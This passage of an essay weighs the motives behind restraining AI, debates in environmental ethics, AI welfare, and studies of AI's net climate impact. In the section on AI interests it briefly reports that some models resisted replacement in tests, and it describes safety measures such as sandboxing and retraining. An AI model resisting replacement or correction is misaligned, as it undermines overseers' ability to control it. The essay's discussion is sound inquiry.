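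Political spending supports the same conclusion. Technology executives and investors fund Leading the Future, a political group that promotes rapid AI development and lighter regulation. The group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its donors include Lonsdale, who warned of an oligopoly. Public First Action, a rival group that backs AI safeguards, had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic has given it $20 million, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to groups tied to the industry, including both camps. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed still lost in November, according to Stan's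 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

Profit is unlikely to favour mainly restraint. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think that competition, profit and speed drive AI development, and that these incentives conflict with safety and sustainability. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the people who get to run AI companies are those who already believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from building it.

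States also have selfish reasons both to restrain AI and to leave it unrestrained. The rivalry with China behind the American export controls also gives companies an argument for lighter rules at home, since any rule can seem to help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how "regulatory leniency becomes the only patriotic option".

### What a selfish motive proves

A limit could be justified even if it came from a company's wish to hurt its rivals, like the delay ordered by the minister with the shabby motive. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge whether a belief is true by where it came from, and people can make the same mistake about whether an action is justified. Immanuel Kant thought that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business deserves no moral credit, but the prices are still fair.

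Some philosophers hold that intention can make an act wrong, as when an employer rejects an applicant out of contempt for her race, but they would rarely say that a useful safety test is wrong because the company that proposed it hoped to profit.

Motive matters more when outsiders can't check the reason for themselves. If a company says that its unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, most people have to take its word for it, and how much its word is worth depends on when the company would say such a thing. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous before anyone speaks, *a* the chance of a warning if it is dangerous and *b* the chance of a warning if it is safe, then after a warning the probability of danger is

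*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous, is 20%, a warning from a disinterested tester who flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones raises it to about 69%. A warning from a company that profits from alarm, and would issue one 90% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous, leaves it at 20%. The company's warning is therefore no evidence either way. People who go from "Anthropic gains from this fear" to "there is nothing to fear" mistakenly treat the warning as evidence that the model is safe.

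By the same rule, a warning is more credible when the company loses money by giving it, because a false alarm is then less likely. A company that postpones a profitable model is therefore more believable than one that only publishes an essay, though publicity may make up for part of the loss. A warning is also more credible if people with nothing to gain agree with it, or if outsiders can inspect the evidence without having to trust the company.

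Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* reasonably argues that scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm asks for regulation. Companies that argue against regulation should face equal scepticism, as *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends, since talk of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. Lonsdale's warning about an oligopoly is more credible because he invests in Anthropic and might gain from that oligopoly, but he also has a stake in the warning as a donor to a group that wants lighter rules.

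Knowing the motive behind a rule can also help predict where the rule will go wrong. If a company wants a law mainly to hinder its competitors, the harm will probably come from details such as the size of company the law exempts or the price of a test. Lawmakers who suspect this can change the size threshold and keep the test.

### Living people protecting their own lives

Protecting one's own life is a much more respectable motive than protecting market share. Most moral traditions permit self-defense, and some regard it as a duty. If a more capable AI had a real chance of killing everyone, few people would call it selfish to oppose it.

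Fear of AI isn't only fear for oneself. In a Pew Research Center poll cited by the R Street Institute, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25% rated its benefits as high. The question was about society, so answers may reflect worry about children, strangers or jobs. When everyone shares a danger, it is also hard to tell selfishness from public spirit. If a limit on AI lowered everyone's risk of death by one in ten thousand, each person would gain very little, but the limit would save an average of 800,000 lives across eight billion people.

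Still, one moral objection to restraint is that it may protect some people while harming others. Suppose a wealthy country delays a system that would have helped farmers elsewhere survive droughts. Its citizens become slightly safer, and the farmers lose harvests. The right to protect oneself has limits in such cases, just as a driver may not swerve into a crowd to avoid a dent.

Someone could reply that the wealthy country hasn't harmed the farmers, only failed to help them. This reply works better for a company that decides not to build a system than for a government that forbids a willing company to supply it. The government is preventing someone else from helping, which most people regard as worse than not helping. But a bystander may hold back a lifeboat if its engine looks likely to explode and kill everyone aboard, including the people it was meant to save. Much of the restraint on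 frontier AI is defended on this ground, and whether the defense holds depends on the size of the danger, not on the wish to survive.

Self-preservation does not always favour restraint. People who are old or ill may want AI to move faster, because it could bring cures in time to help them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He gives these experiences as a reason for urgency in the same essay in which he asks the industry to slow down.

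### Humans above other life

The charge of species selfishness is the broadest of the three. On this view, even someone who wants to save every living and future person is partial if they value other living things only for their effects on people. Whether that partiality is wrong depends on what matters for its own sake.

Anthropocentrism is the view that only human interests matter in themselves. An anthropocentrist can be a committed conservationist, since people need pollinators and a stable climate, and many would be unhappy in a world without whales. But on this view, whales' own interest in living is not a reason to protect them.

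A wider view, often called sentientism, counts every being that can feel pleasure or pain. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert, the philosopher Peter Singer and colleagues, 2022) defends the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Under this principle, a pig's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a person's interest in avoiding the same pain. It doesn't follow that pigs should have the vote, since they have no interest in voting.

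Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems and species matter in themselves, apart from their use to humans. An ecocentrist can regret the loss of a rare moss that no animal eats and no botanist has noticed, while a sentientist can regret it only for the sake of a creature that would be worse off without it.

#### The last man

The Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, devised the best-known test of these views in a 1973 paper, *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* In it, the last man on Earth spends his remaining time destroying every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if one likes. No other people are left to be harmed. Routley thought that traditional Western ethics let people do as they please so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves, and on that principle the last man does nothing wrong. Most people who hear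 the story think he does do something wrong, and if they are right, human interests can't be all that matters.

Anthropocentrists can reply that the story provokes disgust at the man's character, which people mistake for a judgement about trees. Thomas Hill developed a related idea in 1983 when he suggested asking what sort of person would destroy nature so carelessly. Anthropocentrists can also doubt whether anyone imagines the case as described, since a reader may half expect other survivors to appear.

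Sentientists can condemn the killing of the animals because it deprives them of the rest of their lives, even if they feel nothing as they die. Sentientists have more trouble condemning the man if he waits until every animal has died and then burns the last forest. Anyone who thinks this is still wrong has moved towards ecocentrism, or towards the view that each living thing, including plants, has value.

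Routley added a case closer to ordinary life. The last people know they can't have children. They kill off the wild animals humanely and turn all the remaining land into farms, quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or just to keep busy. They aren't vandals, so disgust at their character explains less of the reaction.

Neither of Routley's cases shows how much nature matters compared with people. The last man gains nothing from destroying the forest, so the destruction is wrong even if the forest has very little value. But restraint on AI is supposed to protect human lives, so a critic who calls it species selfishness needs a view about how to weigh those lives against the forests.

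#### The land ethic and its victims

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, offered a standard in *A Sand County Almanac*, published in 1949, the year after he died. He proposed widening the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals. Humans would become ordinary members of that community instead of its conquerors. Under this land ethic, an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

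Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, thought that standard threatened individuals. If the health of the whole decides what is right, an individual is protected only while that protection benefits the whole. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan imagined a choice between killing a rare wildflower and killing a human being, when humans are plentiful. If the flower contributes more to the community, the land ethic seems to allow killing the human. Regan called this "environmental fascism". His objection also applies to deer, which he thought had rights too and which conservationists sometimes shoot to save a forest.

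J. Baird Callicott, Leopold's best-known philosophical defender, replied that the land ethic adds to older duties and doesn't cancel them. People belong to families and human societies as well as to the land, and duties to closer communities usually take priority. Callicott let stronger interests override that priority, so an old forest might outweigh a logger's job but not a logger's life. This position is more humane than the one Regan attacked, but it is also less distinctive, because once human lives nearly always come first, an ecocentrist and a careful anthropocentrist will often agree about what to do.

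#### An AI that saved the biosphere at human expense

These disagreements matter for AI if saving nature ever conflicts with protecting people. For example, an AI might be able to halt the loss of species and restore the world's forests, but only by taking so much farmland out of use that a hundred million people starved. An anthropocentrist would condemn doing this unless the collapse of nature would have killed even more people, and might condemn it even then because nobody had consented.

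Sentientists would disagree about the plan. Those who add up pleasure and pain across species would have to ask whether the extra animals in the restored forests had good lives. Many wild animals die young from hunger or predation, so the total might not favour the forests. Regan would reject the plan outright because it sacrifices individuals for a total. The AI might well have acted rightly on the strict reading of Leopold, but on Callicott's reading it did something terrible.

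So only one fairly extreme view clearly supports such an AI, and people who object to it aren't necessarily guilty of species selfishness. The charge is much stronger when people would lose little. If the AI saved the forests by making beef expensive, ecocentrists, sentientists and anthropocentrists who took the long view would all welcome it. Someone who wanted to block that AI to keep beef cheap would have little defense against the charge.

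### Whose interests alignment covers

Human bias is easier to find in the goals researchers set for AI than in the limits people put on it. If alignment means making an AI pursue human aims, other species will benefit only as far as humans care about them. Hagendorff and colleagues described anthropocentrism as the unquestioned basis of AI ethics, and in 2022 they knew of only five papers in the field that argued for taking animals into account. They suspected that even work on AI and sustainability was usually meant to benefit humans. They also warned that systems trained on human data learn human attitudes, including the habit of treating pigs and dogs very differently. Faster progress would not by itself correct this bias and might spread it.

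In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compared six things that an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. An AI that served interests would need a rule about whose interests count, and he asked whether to include those of animals and people not yet born. He also noted that an approach based on interests could miss the value of the environment in itself. An AI that followed moral values could take all of these into account.

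Gabriel wanted AI to follow fair principles that people could endorse despite their different beliefs, rather than have researchers find the true morality and install it. Animals and forests can't endorse anything, so this approach leaves them dependent on people to represent them. An ecocentrist may find that unfair, although it is hard to see who else could do it.

The Earth alignment principle, which Gaffney and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the planet explicitly among AI's aims. Owen Gaffney, the lead author, wants the business models of AI companies to fit a goal of halving emissions every decade, in addition to human values, as Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney’s new article calls for “Earth Alignment* (2025) reports. The principle has three criteria, summarised in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability*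 (2025):

1. AI should speed the shift to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
2. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power over AI should not become concentrated.
3. AI should strengthen social cohesion and trust, and give people reliable information for looking after the planet.

The proposal is aimed mainly at governments, international organisations, companies and investors. Governments and the United Nations would label an AI system "high" or "unacceptable" risk if it clearly threatened the Earth's stability, and would steer investment towards projects that help. Companies would report the environmental and social effects of their AI and include Earth alignment in their risk assessments. If regulators then kept "unacceptable" systems off the market, they would be restraining AI for the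 sake of the planet.

The principle still departs less from human interests than its name suggests. Ken Takahashi Guevara, one of the co-authors, described its purpose as planetary stability for the benefit of humanity, in both the short and long term. Two of the three criteria are largely about human society, and the first is easy to satisfy, because an AI that did nothing for the planet would pass as long as it didn't get in the way. Takahashi Guevara describes the principle as the agreed vision of a small group of experts, formed after a workshop organised by the Nobel Prize, the US National Academies and Microsoft. He acknowledges that it isn't a research finding and that the group had only one member from the Global South.

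*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) goes a little further in its language than earlier work. It argues that the field has concentrated too much on preventing harm, and calls for AI that actively supports "human and ecological flourishing". Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the phrase has at least reached the companies that build frontier models. However, the paper's account of flourishing draws on research about people. It covers health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships, but has no matching list for ecosystems such as wetlands. Laukkonen and colleagues also want users and communities to choose the goals their systems pursue, because they fear that an AI with its own idea of the good life would become paternalistic. That protects people from having an AI's values imposed on them, but leaves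 the protection of a wetland up to whoever uses the AI.

### The interests AI itself might have

Restraint might also be selfish towards AI. If an AI system could suffer or have desires of its own, people who confined it for their own safety would owe it a justification. Nobody knows whether any current system is like this. Even a small chance matters when companies run millions of copies of a system, although it is unclear how to count copies of the same mind.

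Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that some AI safety measures would raise serious moral questions if people used them on humans or other animals. These include questions about constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration, suffering, death and disenfranchisement. Safety researchers do lock models in sealed environments, test them in invented situations, monitor their internal workings and retrain them to change their goals. After considering how far the comparison with humans and other animals holds, Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between keeping people safe from AI and treating AI well. They recommend looking first for measures that serve both aims, and preparing to handle the conflicts that remain.

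The comparison is imperfect, because switching off a system whose weights are stored may be more like sleep than death, and a system without feelings can't be a victim of surveillance. Some measures appear to help both humans and AI. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a model can have an interest in survival, the promise respects it. It also gives models less reason to resist being replaced, as some had done in tests.

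AI welfare is therefore a reason against some kinds of restraint, mainly those that limit existing systems. It is a much weaker reason against pausing or slowing development, because postponing the training of a new model confines and deceives nobody. If new models might suffer, there is also good reason to learn more before making millions of copies of them. AI welfare also complicates the rescue argument, which values AI for what it can do for the Earth. Someone who believed that AI systems had interests would have to ask whether it was fair to make them work on the climate.

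## What AI can do for the climate and for nature

The rescue argument depends on its second premise, that more capable AI would prevent much of the harm to the climate and to nature. AI already does some environmental work well, but researchers disagree about its total effect. One team expects it to prevent billions of tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year by 2035, and another expects it to make the world hotter by 2100.

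### Tools already in use

Floods cause about $50 billion of damage a year. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's FloodHub issues flood warnings up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries. Many rivers in poorer countries have no gauge to measure their flow, so the software estimates it from weather and terrain. In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google checked this method against past floods. On rivers without gauges, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the leading global system. A warning gives people time to move their families and animals, if it reaches them and they have somewhere to go.

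AI has also improved weather forecasting. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested GraphCast, a model that learned from decades of weather records, against the best conventional system. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height several days ahead. IceNet, from the British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute, forecasts sea ice more accurately than a leading physics-based model.

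Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment, which is harder when much of the supply comes from wind and sun. In 2019 DeepMind announced that its forecasts had raised the value of Google's wind power by about 20%, compared with selling it without advance delivery commitments. The electricity was worth more because it could be promised a day ahead, not because the turbines produced more of it.

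AI has generated far more candidate materials than laboratories can test. GNoME, another DeepMind system, predicted more than 2 million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. Its makers judged about 380,000 of them stable, and other laboratories had independently made 736. When the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A better battery may still come from such a list, but somebody has to make the material, test it and find a cheap way to manufacture it.

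AI also helps people keep track of wildlife. Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a picture whenever something moves, and then have to sort the pictures. In 2018 Mohammad Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a system on 3.2 million pictures from the Serengeti. It could label 99% of them as accurately as human volunteers, which would have saved more than eight years of full-time work.

There is evidence that AI can help protect forests. A free service uses machine learning to spot new clearings in satellite images of tropical forests and sends alerts to subscribers. A 2021 study of 22 countries by Fanny Moffette and colleagues found that the alerts reduced the probability of deforestation by 18% in Africa, but it found no such effect in South America or Asia. Most of the other results concern accuracy or time saved, and many come from the companies that built the tools. They are good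 evidence that the tools work, but they don't measure how many tonnes of carbon or how many species the tools save.

### Savings in three sectors

Stern and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI could reduce greenhouse gas emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles such as cars. These three sectors together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. In 2023 they emitted about 27 billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>-equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The team compared emissions in 2035 with and without AI's help, assuming in both cases that governments follow their announced climate pledges.

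In their model AI can make a clean technology work better, or lead more people to adopt it. Adoption follows an S-curve, which rises slowly while a product is new, then quickly, and finally levels off as the market fills. A product's place on the curve depends on its affordability (its cost relative to the alternatives), its attractiveness (how well it performs and how much people like it) and its accessibility (how easily they can get and use it). Stern and colleagues rated each condition on a five-step scale from −2 to +2 and combined the ratings into a score:

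*m* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × affordability + *w*<sub>2</sub> × attractiveness + *w*<sub>3</sub> × accessibility

The weights *w* differ by sector. Price counts most for electricity, for example, because investors choose power plants largely by cost. Each of the three conditions can have one of five ratings, which gives 125 combinations. The team matched each combination to a level of adoption, using curves drawn from the history of similar technologies. They then judged how AI would change the ratings by 2035.

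On an S-curve, the same improvement has very different effects at different stages of adoption. In the textbook version, where adoption is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), raising the score *m* from −4 to −3 lifts adoption from about 2% to 5%, while raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 lifts adoption from about 38% to 62%. AI therefore helps most with products that are already close to catching on.

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
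|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast supply and demand, and manage batteries and other equipment, so that wind and solar deliver more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Find proteins that make substitutes tastier and cheaper, and encourage people to choose them | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | Organise shared travel, find cheaper batteries and choose sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

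Food accounts for nearly all of the difference between the lowest and highest estimates. Without AI's help, alternative proteins would take 8–14% of the meat and dairy market by 2035. In the team's ambitious scenario this share rises to 18–33%, and in their highly ambitious one to 27–50%, because AI makes the substitutes as cheap as meat and dairy in every category. More than half of the top estimate, 3.0 of 5.4 billion tonnes, therefore depends on a very large change in what people eat within about a decade.

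The electricity figure also looks optimistic. It assumes that AI can raise the load factor of wind and solar (the share of their maximum output that they deliver) by up to 20%. But better management mainly saves power that would otherwise go unused, so a grid that leaves 5% of its wind power unused can gain only about 5% this way.

Outsiders can't rerun the calculation because the consultancy Systemiq, which employs several of the authors, keeps the data confidential. Stern and colleagues had themselves criticised two earlier estimates, partly because the methods had not been fully disclosed. Microsoft with PwC had put the possible savings at 1.5–4% of global emissions by 2030, and Google with BCG had put them at 5–10%. The newer estimate is cautious in one respect, since it covers only AI in its current form and leaves out inventions that a more capable system might make.

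### Data centres and their electricity

Stern and colleagues compared these savings with the emissions from powering all the world's data centres, including those that do nothing for the climate. They expected those emissions to grow by 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Even with the smallest saving and the largest increase, AI would still bring a net saving of 1.6 billion tonnes.

Newer projections strengthen this part of their case. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, projected that data-centre emissions would double to about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. That total is below even the lowest increase in the earlier estimate. Data centres would then produce about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Stern and colleagues were probably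 too pessimistic in assuming that electricity would be as dirty in 2035 as in 2022.

Data centres' electricity use is still growing quickly. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while world demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by data centres built for AI grew by 50%. In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand. In its November outlook it raised this to about 1,000 and projected that their carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70% by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

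Data centres worldwide will therefore need roughly 100 terawatt-hours more electricity each year. This is about a tenth of the growth in renewable output, which should be about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year over the same period, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. The effect is much larger where data centres cluster. US developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough are planning their own gas-fired plants, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, mostly in the United States.

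### The rebound effect

Stern and colleagues left out two things that could shrink the savings: the rebound effect and AI's use in high-emission industries. The rebound effect is the extra consumption that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. For example, suppose an AI route planner cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10%, and its owner, who now pays less per trip, drives 4% further. The car uses 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 of the fuel it used before, a saving of 6.4%. The size of the rebound is

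rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

which here is 1 − 6.4/10, or 36%. If it exceeds 100%, the improvement increases consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal, because more efficient steam engines made it worthwhile to use steam for many more purposes.

AI may be a modern example. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so if that trend held, they did at least fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but some happened because cheaper computing made new uses affordable. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

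Rebounds could reduce the savings in any of the three sectors. Shared cars, for instance, lower emissions if they replace private ones but may raise them if they replace buses. Stern and colleagues point out that rebounds can also help, since energy saved in a factory might power equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

Oil and gas companies use AI too. If it helps them find and pump oil more cheaply, the extra emissions aren't included in the 2035 estimate. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, use oil and gas as one of three case studies of environmental harm that comes from using AI rather than from powering it. They list rebound effects among the mechanisms that amplify such harm, but say the harm is hard to quantify.

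The IEA estimates that established uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy that homes, businesses and vehicles consume, if people overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in the same year. On these figures the two effects may roughly cancel, and the IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than either.

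### AI in a model of the whole economy

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) follows the effects of growth to the end of the century. It adds AI to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that helped its developer, William Nordhaus, win a Nobel prize. In DICE, economic output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages output. To make people as well off as possible over time, an imaginary planner decides every five years how much the world should consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions.

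Their version divides the world's capital, meaning its buildings, machines and equipment, into ordinary capital *K* and AI capital *K*<sub>AI</sub>. Yearly emissions are

*E* = (1 − *μ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × (*σK* + *σ*<sub>AI</sub>*K*<sub>AI</sub>)

Each *σ* is the carbon emitted each year per dollar of that kind of capital, and it is higher for AI. *Ω* is the share of emissions that AI's useful applications save, and *μ* is the share that climate policy removes. AI raises emissions directly by adding to *K*<sub>AI</sub>, and indirectly because a richer and more automated economy builds more of everything else.

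In one scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other it brings something like a new industrial revolution. The table shows the results under weak climate policy, with a world average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

| | DICE without added AI | Modest growth | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
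| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Share of AI's benefits lost to climate costs | – | 21% | 27% |

AI therefore adds about 0.1°C in the modest scenario and 0.8°C in the other. To cancel its own emissions, it would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity (the carbon emitted per dollar of output) by about 28% in the modest scenario and 90% in the other. In the second case, world carbon intensity in 2050 would have to fall from Pakistan's present level to Sweden's. Sweden, which taxes carbon, took 26 years to achieve a comparable decline.

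The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI's applications can never save more than 10% of emissions. Ye and colleagues also tried limits of up to about 20% in their sensitivity tests, but all of these are below 28%, so they could hardly have found that AI offsets its own emissions. They also kept the original DICE estimates of what it costs to cut emissions, so AI never makes carbon removal or clean steel cheaper in the model. Both choices are reasonable given the published evidence, but they rule out the breakthroughs that Amodei and Hassabis hope for, so the result is not evidence that AI won't deliver something like cheap fusion power.

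Even so, Ye and colleagues find in their main results that AI's benefits are several times larger than its climate costs, and they don't conclude that the world would be better off without AI. The balance is less certain if warming does more damage than they assume. Under the harsher of two alternative damage estimates, climate costs in the modest scenario are 106% of AI's benefits.

The model also measures everything in terms of human consumption. It puts the harm to ecosystems from 3°C of warming at 0.23% of world output, with another 0.19% for wetlands. An ecocentrist would reject those figures, and so might an anthropocentrist who thought people depended on nature more than its market value reflects.

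Good climate policy removes most of the loss. Under the model's optimal carbon tax, the climate costs of AI fall from 1.59% of consumption to 0.28% in the modest scenario, and from 23.24% to 0.99% in the fast-growth scenario. Warming still reaches 2.8°C or 3.3°C by 2100, depending on the scenario, because this tax balances the damage from warming against the cost of preventing it. A stricter policy that holds warming to 2°C reduces AI's benefits by about 11% in the modest scenario and 3% in the fast-growth one. It also makes AI a better investment, because AI is more useful in a less damaged economy. In the fast-growth scenario, the optimal share of output to invest in AI in 2100 rises from 5.1% under weak policy to 12.7% under the 2°C limit.

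### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams disagree surprisingly little about what AI's applications can do in the near future. Ye and colleagues assume that these will save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, just below the bottom of Stern and colleagues' range and more than twice the IEA's 2025 estimate of 1.4 billion. Their conclusions differ because of what they do next:

1. **They count more of AI's footprint.** Stern and colleagues count the electricity that data centres use. Ye and colleagues also count emissions from making the equipment and the buildings.
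2. **They add economic growth.** In the estimate for 2035, AI makes particular activities cleaner but doesn't make the world richer. In DICE it does both, and richer people consume more.
3. **They continue to 2100.** Small differences in growth compound over decades. An economy that grows by 1.8% a year doubles in 39 years, while one that grows by 4.1% doubles in 17. Meanwhile the savings can't exceed a tenth of emissions. By 2100, even in the modest scenario, applications save about 8 billion tonnes a year, but computing adds 9.9 billion and extra growth adds 12.8 billion.
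4. **They assume weaker climate policy.** Stern and colleagues expect governments to follow their pledges. In the main runs of DICE, governments do little for the rest of the century, so most growth still burns fossil fuel.

Both studies could be right if AI lowers emissions in the 2030s and raises them later. The nearer-term estimate requires fewer guesses, but it leaves out the effect that may matter most in the long run. Ye and colleagues include that effect but may exaggerate it. The IEA expects economic growth from AI to come mainly in knowledge-based services in rich countries, which need less energy per dollar than factories do. Neither study covers what would happen if AI produced a major invention.

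Climate policy matters more than AI for the rescue argument. In the fast-growth scenario, AI adds 0.8°C to warming by 2100, but the difference between weak policy and the 2°C limit is 2.2°C. The argument's second premise is that more capable AI *would* prevent much of the harm. These studies support the weaker claim that AI *could* prevent some of it if governments also made pollution expensive. Without such policies, faster progress in AI might well make the climate worse. There is less evidence about the rest of nature, because both studies measure greenhouse gases and neither estimates AI's effect on the other planetary boundaries. Replacing a third of the world's meat and dairy would probably ease the pressure on several of them, since livestock take up so much land and feed crops need so much fertiliser.

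### Knowledge, building, money and politics

Many people doubt that AI can save the climate because they think humans already know roughly what to do but are slow to build it, pay for it and agree on it. Gordon similarly objects that inventions may not change political relations quickly enough, and Rockström remarks that people already have the solutions.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. If a share *k* of a project's time goes on research and AI makes that research *s* times faster, the project takes

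(1 − *k*) + *k*/*s*

of its original time. Suppose a new kind of power plant needs three years of research and seven years of permits and construction. AI that does the research ten times faster shortens the project from 10 years to 7.3. Infinitely fast research would shorten it only to 7.

A considerable share of the necessary emission cuts, though probably less than half, depends on new knowledge. In 2021 the IEA calculated that technologies not yet on the market would have to provide almost half of the cuts needed in 2050 to reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. Its 2023 update lowered this to about 35%, because several technologies had reached the market since. The rest would come from things people can already buy, such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars.

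Building and connecting those things is often the slow part. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Money is scarce where it would do the most good. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023, according to Stern and colleagues. Political action also lags far behind knowledge. Economists have recommended carbon taxes for decades, and the standard DICE model estimates the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at $84. The average carbon price in the model's weak-policy scenario is less than a tenth of that.

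Optimists can reply that AI could ease these obstacles too. Up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues could connect soon if grid companies used existing lines better and regulators allowed more flexible connections. Software helps companies use lines better by predicting how much power each can safely carry. AI might also make borrowing cheaper. Lenders charge more to finance a solar farm in a country they know little about, and Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could combine the records of many past projects to estimate the risk more fairly.

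AI can also help with policy. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to examine about 1,500 climate policies from 41 countries and found only 63 cases of large emission cuts. Knowing which policies worked could help governments avoid repeating the ones that did not. A more capable AI might design machines that build power lines and factories with far less labour, which would shorten both the seven years and the three years in the example.

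This reply is strongest on price. Solar electricity became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, and many governments and companies that would never have accepted a high carbon tax now build solar farms to save money. If AI made clean steel cheaper than ordinary steel, or beef substitutes cheaper than beef, switching to them would take much less political will. Research can therefore reduce political obstacles, which the formula above leaves out because it treats the time for research and the time for everything else as independent.

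But for now AI is also adding to the queues, because data centres need many of the same transformers and grid connections as wind and solar farms. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists these among the bottlenecks on data centre growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck.

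Energy companies have been slow to use existing AI. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Access to data is another barrier, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. More capable AI might make up for missing skills, but it can't analyse records that a company refuses to share. Companies may also have little commercial reason to apply AI to climate change without active public policy, Stern warned in a statement published by the London School of Economics.

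Some obstacles are conflicts of interest, which better information doesn't remove. A coal company loses money when a cheaper technology replaces its mines, and it may spend heavily to delay the change. A rancher who clears forest for pasture usually knows what this does to the forest. A government can learn about the clearing from satellite alerts within days, but it still has to send someone to stop it or pay the rancher to leave the trees standing.

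## What is lost when AI is limited

The rescue argument's third premise is that restraint stops or delays AI's help. Whether that is true depends on which kind of AI provides the help. Most of the environmental tools now in use are narrow AI systems, while most proposed limits concern frontier models.

### Which AI the environment needs

Narrow AI learns well when it has many examples of right answers or a simulator to practise in. Weather records and labelled wildlife pictures provide such examples. The table sorts the main environmental uses on this basis, and its last three rows are guesses about work that nobody has done yet.

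| Environmental use | Kind of AI |
|---|---|
| Forecasting floods, weather and sea ice | Narrow, in use |
| Forecasting wind power for the grid | Narrow, in use |
| Recognising animals and forest clearings in pictures | Narrow, in use |
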